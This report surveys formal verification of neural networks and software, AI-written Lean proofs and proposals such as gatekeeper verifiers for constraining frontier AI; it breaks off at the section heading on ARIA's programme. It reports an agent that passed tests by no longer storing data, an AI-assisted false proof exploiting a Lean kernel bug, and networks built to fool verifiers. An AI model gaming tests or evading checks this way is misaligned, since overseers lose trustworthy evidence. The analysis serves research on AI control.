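A transformer computes a "query" and a "key" for each token, and multiplies one token's query by another's key to determine the attention weight between them. Products of two uncertain numbers are harder to bound than ReLUs. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. When q = 1 and k = 0, the first bound gives 1 and the second gives the correct answer, 0. When q = 0 and k = 1, the first bound is correct and the second is too high. A verifier that uses only one of these bounds will therefore overestimate the product for some values of q and k.

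In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two bounds. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), so they can reuse the existing methods for ReLUs. They tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. They tried to prove that the label stays the same when the numbers representing certain words change slightly. Their method was more precise than the earlier one on most of the 1,400 tasks, but somewhat slower. They still describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

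The largest language model in this line of work is GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters and dates from 2019. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, computed bounds for each of its 144 attention heads separately. On every head, the bounds were tighter than those from CROWN, the method underlying α,β-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case for a head is NP-hard once the query can vary, even with only two tokens, so an efficient exact method for every case is very unlikely. CROWN's bounds are loose partly because it bounds each operation separately and adds up worst cases that may not be able to occur together. This is the x − x problem, which already appears inside a single head. Nobody has a comparable result for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small together.

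### Proofs based on interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of this kind to prove how often a model is right over all its inputs (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). This is a much broader property than robustness around one input.

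"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the models work. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check a limited set of sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, and use the results to bound the accuracy on all the others. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

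| Model | Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | Try every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion operations |
| Largest of four numbers | Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million operations |
| Largest of four numbers | Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million operations |
| Combining permutations | Use the symmetry of the task | At least 95%, for 45% of the networks | A third of trying every input |
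| Language model with 33 million parameters | Use features found automatically | None for the whole model | – |

The 95.3% proof is impressive because it loses less than five percentage points while using about four million times less computation than trying every input. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 loses 25 more points.

The permutation networks come from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects, so there are only 14,400 inputs. Earlier researchers had published two competing explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either, but they got one from their own, more complete explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a test of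 whether an explanation is good.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all layers of a model with one shared list of features. The proof tracks the error of this description through the layers:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

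Here K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. In an invented example where K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. For a real model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within some layers but none for the whole model.

### Rounding and hardware

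Most verifiers treat arithmetic on real numbers as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests are running at the same time. The same model can therefore give slightly different results for the same prompt.

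*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. This misled every verifier they tested. They argue that a guarantee for the network as it runs is much harder to compute than one for the idealised network.

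The competition's organisers have to deal with this too. In 2026 they recomputed every counterexample with one fixed version of the software and allowed a difference of 0.0001 in the output. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline verdicts still depend on numerical details.

For an ordinary image classifier with a wide margin, rounding probably matters little. It matters more if someone may have tampered with the weights. It also matters more for language models, because a tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it. Developers could avoid the problem by running models in whole-number arithmetic, as suggested in the 2020 paper, or by fixing the order of every calculation, which usually makes them somewhat slower.

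### Honesty and harmlessness have no formal definition

Gross and colleagues' method works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Specifying the task of finding the largest of four numbers takes one line. Specifying honesty would require formal definitions of what a sentence claims and of what the model represents as true, and neither has an accepted definition. Harmlessness is also hard to specify, because it depends partly on what the reader does with the model's answer.

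Researchers can instead verify small sentence classifiers, such as the two in the competition. One decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other screens medical questions. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A proof of this doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot that would answer the question. A paraphrase can also fall outside the box, and a point inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Even for this modest property, 662 of the 1,080 instances had a counterexample.

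Developers could train another model to score answers for harmfulness and then try to prove that the score stays low. A low score would be a formal property, but the proof would not cover harmful answers that the scoring model fails to recognise.

### Do the bounds have to be exact?

Supporters of formal methods can fairly reply that bounds don't have to be exact. A guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy is useful even if the true figure is 99.9%. If a dangerous output requires a value above 3 and the true maximum is 1, an upper bound of 2 is enough to rule it out.

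Guarantees can also be probabilistic. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to bound how often a model produces unsafe output, rather than prove that it never does. Two of the competition tools offer a probabilistic method because it scales better to large networks.

If a model handles a million randomly chosen prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million. At a billion prompts a day, this statistical bound still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. It also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their prompts deliberately.

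Worst-case bounds tend to become too loose to be useful well before models reach frontier size. Some proofs by Gross and colleagues guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy for models that were right 99.9% of the time. They attribute this to "noise", the parts of a network that the explanation behind the proof doesn't cover. If nobody knows how the noise in different parts combines, the proof has to assume the worst combination, which loosens the bound further with every layer. More computing power helps because the verifier can split the problem into more cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Worst-case bounds are currently too loose for whole frontier models, though they may well be good enough for a small filter or a single component.

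### Has progress on benchmarks led to use?

There is little public evidence of industrial use so far. The best-documented case is Collins Aerospace, whose maintenance network was the subject of the study with EASA. The company has a second benchmark in the competition, a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. In 2026, four tools settled all six of its instances, each time by finding a counterexample, so none of the results proved that the network works correctly. Counterexamples can be useful to an engineer, but finding them is closer to testing than to giving a guarantee.

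Companies sell verification tools for neural networks, and MathWorks and SafeIntelligence paid for the computing in the 2026 competition. Some of these companies' customers may use such tools without publishing anything, so the lack of public cases is fairly weak evidence that the tools go unused. Still, no public case takes the technique beyond step 2, and the Collins study reached that step only on a generous reading.

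Verifiers have become much faster since the first ACAS Xu proofs. If speed had been the main obstacle, some product would probably have appeared by now. Whether proofs were automatic also didn't distinguish the earlier successes from the failures. Even with a faster verifier, engineers at an aircraft manufacturer would still need a property worth proving and a regulator prepared to accept the proof.

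## Has AI made proofs cheap enough to change the pattern?

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but companies have so far changed little about what they ship. In 2026, language models wrote machine-checked proofs for a compression library, a cryptography library and a proof checker, work that would once have taken specialists years. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal description matches the real program. Many earlier demonstrations also went years without users after the proof was finished, so making proofs easier to produce will probably speed up adoption in some fields and make little difference in others.

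### Twenty lines of proof per line of code

The seL4 proof has more than 20 lines for every line of C, and it took about nine times as long as designing and writing the kernel. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) argues that few programmers use languages such as Rocq and Lean because of this kind of overhead.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof assistant rejects faulty ones automatically. As Langley points out, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists. A language model can submit clumsy attempts until one passes, and nobody has to read the result. Langley names two exceptions. Engineers have to adapt proofs when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the computer's memory. He thinks AI may make adapting proofs much less of a problem. The memory problem didn't stop him from building a decompressor for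 the Zstandard format in Lean.

### lean-zip

zlib is a C library for compressing data that countless programs use. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude convert it to Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude first wrote a readable version of the format, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved theorems about this version, and work began on a faster version with a proof that the two are equivalent. The main theorem is:

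decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

This holds for any data d smaller than 1 GB and for every compression level. Claude set the size limit, which the format does not require, at a value large enough to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. He reports that Claude needed minimal human guidance and no special training in proofs.

The theorem is weaker than it may look, because a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies it if the decompressor does the same. It also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, so on its own it doesn't rule out mistakes with files from other programs. The tests and further proofs about parts of the format fill some of this gap.

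In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't stop searching because the code was verified. The agent ran the library about 105 million times on generated and damaged files and found no memory errors in the verified code. As with CompCert, the bugs it did find were in unproved code. One was a crash in the archive reader, and the other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file could trigger either one.

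The proof also helped make the code faster. AI agents repeatedly rewrote parts of lean-zip, and a change counted only if the proof still worked. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that lean-zip then compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica contrasts this with an agent that had only to pass tests. That agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the tests still passed.

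### Other AI-written proofs of software

lean-zip was fairly easy to specify, and later projects took on harder targets. Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptography library whose assembly code and proofs both come from language models. It includes every algorithm that pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, relies on. Amazon, by comparison, needed more than three person-years for proofs about 700 lines of s2n. The developers of Verified Garbage maintain widely used cryptographic libraries themselves, but they call this one an experiment.

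Claude also wrote con-leche, a proof checker for Lean, and a proof that the checker never accepts a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker on Lean's main mathematics library.

*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a project whose sole aim was to write a fast program. FizzBuzz is a children's counting game that programmers use as an exercise, and for years they have competed to print its output as fast as possible. Over a few weeks, AI agents wrote a version that ran faster than the fastest human-written one on the same machine.

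| Program | Published | What the proof covers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | February 2026 | Decompression reverses compression, below 1 GB | Gave minimal guidance |
| con-leche | October 2026 | The checker accepts no contradiction, if set theory is consistent | One expert supervised heavily |
| Verified Garbage | November 2026 | Assembly for six processor families matches its specification, and its timing reveals no secrets | Reviewed the AI-written specifications |
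| FizzBuzz | December 2026 | Every byte that 1,053 lines of assembly print, on up to 64 threads | Set the task |

None of these projects seems to have published an account of working hours and computing costs like seL4's, so there is no new ratio to compare with the old one. The nearest comparison is from mathematics. De Moura reports that one mathematician with an AI agent formalised the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, writing 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalisation had taken dozens of people more than a year.

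### Sixteen fixes to the Agent SDK

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for bugs in the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications with Claude. The AI described the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on the order of events.

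Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but argue that it doesn't show that the SDK is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is sound. Claude's Lean code is its interpretation of the program, and a proof about that interpretation may not hold for the program itself. An invented example shows how this can happen:

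```
function withdraw(amount) {
    if (balance >= amount) {
        notify();
        balance = balance - amount;
    }
}
```

Suppose the Lean version treats `notify` as a message with no effect on the account. Lean will then accept a proof that a withdrawal can't make the balance negative. That proof is valid for the Lean version, but in the real program, `notify` might run code that calls `withdraw` again. If the balance is 10, two withdrawals of 10 can both pass the test before either subtracts anything, leaving a balance of −10.

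An engineer can check a bug found in the Lean version by trying it on the real program, and loses only a little time if it doesn't occur there. A proof offers no similar test of whether it also holds for the real program. An inaccurate Lean version can therefore still help engineers find bugs, but it can't guarantee that none remain.

Engineers can close the gap between a program and its formal description by writing the program in Lean itself, as with lean-zip, or by translating it into Lean with fixed rules, as Aeneas does for Rust programs. Correcting an error in one of the rules fixes every translation that the error affected, whereas a language model can make a different mistake each time. It takes less work to run the program and its formal description on the same random inputs and compare the results, which catches some errors but doesn't prove that the two always match.

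### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Benchmarks suggest that language models are much better at writing formal text that a tool accepts than at getting its meaning right. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, which tests how well language models write TLA+ descriptions of real systems. The leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements the Raft protocol, its answer passed every check but largely reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd.

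The same problem affects Lean and Verus, a verification tool for Rust. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, AI-written specifications for Verus left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models used as reviewers missed a quarter of these failures, so a second AI can't yet replace a human reviewer.

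A false statement can even become provable when it is translated into a formal language. FaithformBench gave a translation model the deliberately wrong claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong claim became a theorem. The study found silent corrections of this kind in all the specialised translation models it tested, and they were worst in the models that translated correct statements best.

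### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Mathematicians have the same difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, proposes four questions to ask before relying on such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them:

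1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second checker agree?

A computer can answer all of these questions except the first, which needs someone who understands both Lean and the subject. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

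Artificial Wasteland asked the same questions about 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six checkers accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. More checkers would not have caught these overstatements, because they check only the proofs.

Reviewing the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is famously long. Understanding the Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. Software has the same problem, since before relying on Verified Garbage, a reviewer has to check its descriptions of the cryptographic algorithms and of every processor instruction the code uses.

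*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection, to the proof OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". The paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether the written argument is right, but any valid Lean proof establishes the theorem if the Lean statement is correct. For software, it hardly matters how a proof reaches its conclusion. The paper also proves that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't show how often translations fail in practice.

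### The bug in Lean's kernel

The checker can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks every proof step.

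*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel failed to check certain parameters of data types, which made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. Nanoda did check them, but it had an unrelated bug, so both accepted the false proof. Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Gopinathan reported the kernel bug on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

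In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used a security AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught them all. But Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes another kernel bug for which nanoda also accepted the false proof. A second checker therefore helps but isn't completely reliable.

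Lean has since begun shipping with four more checkers, including con-leche and a Rust translation of it, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. These make it much less likely that a bug in a checker lets a false proof through. Kernel bugs are probably a smaller problem than wrong specifications, because developers can fix a kernel once for everyone, while each new program needs its own specification.

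Even when AI makes a proof easy to produce, checking it can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The Xena Project ran out of memory when trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to projects of this size.

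### The case that old lags no longer apply

If the work of writing proofs was the main barrier, the long waits of the past are a poor guide to the future. Some people did give up on proofs because of the effort. An engineer writing for zkSecurity had wanted for about ten years to try a 2013 method for writing verified assembly, but was put off by the manual work, which AI agents now do.

If proofs became easy to produce, some obstacles that held back earlier projects would also disappear. LLVM changes too often for people to maintain a full proof, but an AI could repair the proof after each change. The Lean team already does something similar on a smaller scale, updating con-leche's proof while it redesigns the kernel. Proofs can also make code faster, as with lean-zip, and the speed gives customers another reason to switch.

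Automatic proofs were about as common among the earlier failures as among the successes, which seems to count against this view. But most of the older automatic tools handled narrow properties, such as whether a Windows driver releases a lock. Proofs of full correctness still took experts years, so no earlier case shows what happens when such proofs also become much easier to produce.

### The case that they still do

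The lags mostly began after researchers finished a major proof. For seL4 and CompCert, much of the later work went into debugging support, system services, customer support and certification.

If proofs had required no effort, the original seL4 project would have taken a tenth of the work, but Amazon's authorisation component would still have taken more than two thirds. AI can also speed up the remaining work, but it does the same for unverified software, so this gives verified software no advantage.

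Some proofs that took little effort, such as Tokeneer's and the later ones about the ACAS Xu networks, led to no known product either. The benchmark results also support this side, because they show AI is still unreliable at writing specifications.

The evidence suggests that AI has changed the pattern only in part. Making proofs easier to write should matter most for components that have an exact definition and a stable interface, such as cryptography, compression and file formats. Verified cryptography was already spreading quickly before AI wrote the proofs, so the main change there may be that developers verify many more functions. Most of the delay between demonstration and industrial use probably remains where nobody has agreed on a specification, as with collision avoidance or an AI model's honesty. Small demonstrations are also weaker evidence of later use than they were, because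 AI makes them easy to produce even with techniques that industry will never adopt.

### Have companies changed what they do?

A few companies use Lean for software in production, but mostly in ways that don't depend on proofs being easy to produce. Cedar is a language in which Amazon's customers write rules about who may access what. Its production code is in Rust. Engineers prove properties of a Lean version about a tenth as long, and compare the two on about 100 million random tests every night, according to de Moura. Microsoft has gone further with its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, where researchers use Aeneas and AI to verify parts of the Rust code. Experts remain responsible for the important specifications.

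Other efforts are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026) described Signal Shot, a project with the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. NVIDIA's cuda-oxide, a tool for writing graphics-processor programs in Rust, has a preview feature that uses Lean to rule out memory errors and certain timing errors. The feature doesn't check that a program computes the right result, and Pasham (2026), in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, warns users to expect bugs in it.

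Con-leche is the clearest example of an AI-written proof in released software. It reached step 1 when it was published, and arguably step 3 in October 2026, when Lean began to include it. But it is an optional extra check, and the organisation that develops Lean also supervised the proof, so its adoption didn't depend on persuading an outside customer.

Companies can also respond to AI-written code without using proofs. StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, announced in February 2026 that AI agents write and test its code and that no human reviews it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that the engineers write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. StrongDM has made specification the main human task, as supporters of formal methods recommend, but it relies on tests to check the code against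 the specifications.

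## By which routes could formal methods constrain frontier AI?

Formal methods could constrain frontier AI by four routes. Researchers could prove properties of a model's weights, let the AI take only actions that a checker can prove safe in a mathematical model of the world, verify the software and hardware around it, or write formal rules for what it may do or output. Companies already use the last two in products, though rarely to contain a frontier model. The second route would constrain AI more directly, but it seems not to have been publicly demonstrated on a working power grid or similar system. The British research programme that set out to demonstrate it has turned to tools and cybersecurity.

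| Route | What the proof covers | Main assumption | Closest earlier case | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about weights | The network's outputs for a range of inputs | Someone can write the property as a formula | ACAS Xu networks | Small networks only |
| Checker with a world model | The consequences of each proposed action | The world model leaves out nothing that matters | Driverless trains | Research and proposals |
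| Verified surroundings | The software or hardware that contains or protects the AI | Chips, devices and people behave as described | seL4 on Boeing's helicopter | Verified components in products, few of them built for AI |
| Formal rules | Whether each request or answer obeys the rules | The rules are right, and nothing bypasses the check | SLAM's rules for Windows drivers | In commercial use |

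### Proofs about the weights

Supporters and critics largely agree that verifying a frontier model's weights directly is infeasible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis and likes formal verification in general, calls weights "completely intractable to reason about", even in a model with only a few billion parameters. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann defends formal methods against most other criticisms but largely agrees about the weights. Steve Omohundro, one of the most committed supporters, writes in a comment on that post that methods for bounding a network's outputs are unlikely to be practical for transformers.

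Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI, considers the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues roughly a negative result. Even for toy transformers, the computation needed to verify the proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width. At that rate, a model ten times as wide would need nearly a thousand times as much computation.

Formal methods can still verify small networks, which can be useful as parts of a larger system. According to Ammann, a world model may contain such networks.

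### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to check what an AI does rather than how it works inside. Their co-authors include Omohundro, the physicist Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped to build Reluplex. Their framework has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
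- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, to show that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model.

The AI cannot act on the world directly. It proposes an action, and a "gatekeeper" lets the action through only if the verifier accepts it. A proof needs a world model to cover outcomes such as whether two aircraft stay apart. Without one, it can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, as with the ten ACAS Xu properties.

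Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. World models range from none at all (level 0), through a black-box simulator trained on data (level 1), to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in all contexts. The verifier's scale starts with no guarantee and ad hoc tests, and ends with a proof short enough for people to read (level 10). Only levels 8 to 10 on this scale give strong guarantees. The weakest of the three parts limits the overall guarantee, so a level-9 proof about a level-1 simulator would still reveal little about the real world.

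The world model also has to represent uncertainty. It can assign probabilities to some events, but for others, such as what an individual person will do, it might only list the possibilities, and the verifier then has to check all of them.

### One action on a power grid

In an invented example, a town gets its electricity from a battery, a local gas plant, and two power lines that can each carry 100 MW. An AI proposes to switch off the gas plant for the next ten minutes and draw 40 MW from the battery instead.

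1. According to the world model, demand will stay between 120 and 135 MW, the battery will deliver between 38 and 40 MW, and at most one line will fail.
2. The specification requires that no line carries more than 100 MW and that every customer has power.
3. The verifier looks for the worst case, in which demand is 135 MW, the battery delivers 38 MW and one line fails. The other line then carries 97 MW, so the gatekeeper allows the action.

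If the AI had requested only 30 MW from the battery, with the same possible shortfall of 2 MW, the gatekeeper would have rejected the request because the remaining line might have had to carry 107 MW.

Any of the three parts can be wrong:

- **World model:** On an unusually hot day, demand might reach 145 MW. The remaining line would then have to carry 107 MW, although the proof was valid. A storm could also bring down both lines.
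- **Specification:** If the engineers had forgotten to require that every customer has power, the AI could have met the specification by cutting off the town. Even the full version doesn't stop the AI from draining the battery before the evening peak.
- **Verifier:** A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, as happened with Lean's kernel in July 2026. The program that sends commands to the grid might also send a different command from the one that the verifier checked.

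Small errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten-minute steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 98.6% for a day but only about 0.5% for a year. The real probability could be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but the proof can't show that.

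The usual remedy is to monitor the system while it runs. If measured demand rises above 135 MW, the world model is wrong and a simpler backup controller takes over. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still rescue the system. Suppose the gas plant takes 20 minutes to start and the battery has 50 minutes of charge left. Every ten minutes, the verifier checks that the battery would still have at least 20 minutes of charge 20 minutes later. The check passes at 50 and 40 minutes. At 30 minutes, the battery would have only ten minutes left, so the backup takes over and starts the plant. The verifier never has to look more than 20 minutes ahead, but the design still assumes that the gas plant will start.

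The closest earlier case is the URBALIS 400 train-control system, whose engineers had to model how train positions in the software relate to the trains' actual positions. Trains are a favourable case because a stopped train is usually safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, and the same is true of a power grid.

### The dispute over world models

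Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

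Ammann replies that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees supports a valid proof as long as the temperature does stay below 50. Engineers can therefore choose cautious ranges, although this rules out some safe actions. Martinez Suñe adds that the framework doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

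Using ranges answers the charge that supporters promise certainty, but somebody still has to show that the ranges are wide enough. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, and would prefer that researchers examine the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps because a regulator can challenge a written assumption about peak demand more easily than one hidden in training data.

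Ammann also thinks the framework suits only fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Replying to her post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is important. This criticism seems largely fair, because many uses of frontier models involve language. Supporters can still argue that safer power grids and water systems would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do.

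Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" but was willing to be persuaded by a demonstration, even if that meant losing a bet. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework paper was less than a year old. By late 2026 the paper was more than two years old, and there still seemed to be no demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that runtime monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks.

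Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs but much less with world models and specifications, which are harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples, while people check the result. The benchmarks in the previous section support Dickson, but AI is improving quickly, so that may soon change.

### What would a safe DNA synthesiser prove?

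Tegmark and Omohundro published a more ambitious proposal in 2023. They want "provably compliant systems", in which every component, down to the sensors and chips, has a proof that it meets its specification. Omohundro argues that powerful AIs will find and exploit every weakness in a complex system, so any system without a proof of safety is likely to be unsafe. Even if he is right that proofs are necessary, engineers may be unable to produce them.

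One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA but provably can't make dangerous DNA. Critics and supporters have understood this in at least three ways:

| Property | Who describes it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA is safe for humans | Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson, as critics | Biologists can't predict everything that a sequence does in the body |
| The DNA is on an approved list | Omohundro | Experts have to decide what belongs on the list |
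| The DNA can't produce a virus that enters human cells | Ammann | Someone has to predict how viral proteins interact with those on the surface of human cells |

Hatfield-Dodds estimates, presumably not quite literally, that proving the first property would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed to prove that arbitrary DNA is safe. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA, and the machine would reject everything else.

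Omohundro's version is by far the easiest to prove, because comparing a sequence with a list is exact, like computing a cryptographic function. But the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. Ammann's version could allow new sequences without a board's approval, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it doesn't cover toxins. Dalrymple and colleagues go further than both by suggesting an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, which is much closer to the property that the critics consider out of reach.

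### Would anyone choose a gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper could also be too expensive or restrictive to use. Hatfield-Dodds raises this objection to a related idea, which is to use verified software written by AI in place of more general AI. Ordinary software probably can't match machine learning at the tasks it does best. An AI that only answers questions is also easy to turn into one that acts, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry that action out automatically, and repeat. Omohundro answers that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a powerful AI could accept formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs.

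That answer works only for problems that people can state formally, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much valuable work this covers. The earlier cases also suggest that customers adopt verification most readily when it fits their existing systems, and a gatekeeper fits them poorly, at least at first. Before a grid operator can use one, engineers have to build a world model and agree on a specification. The AI can then take only the actions that the verifier can approve in time.

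### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

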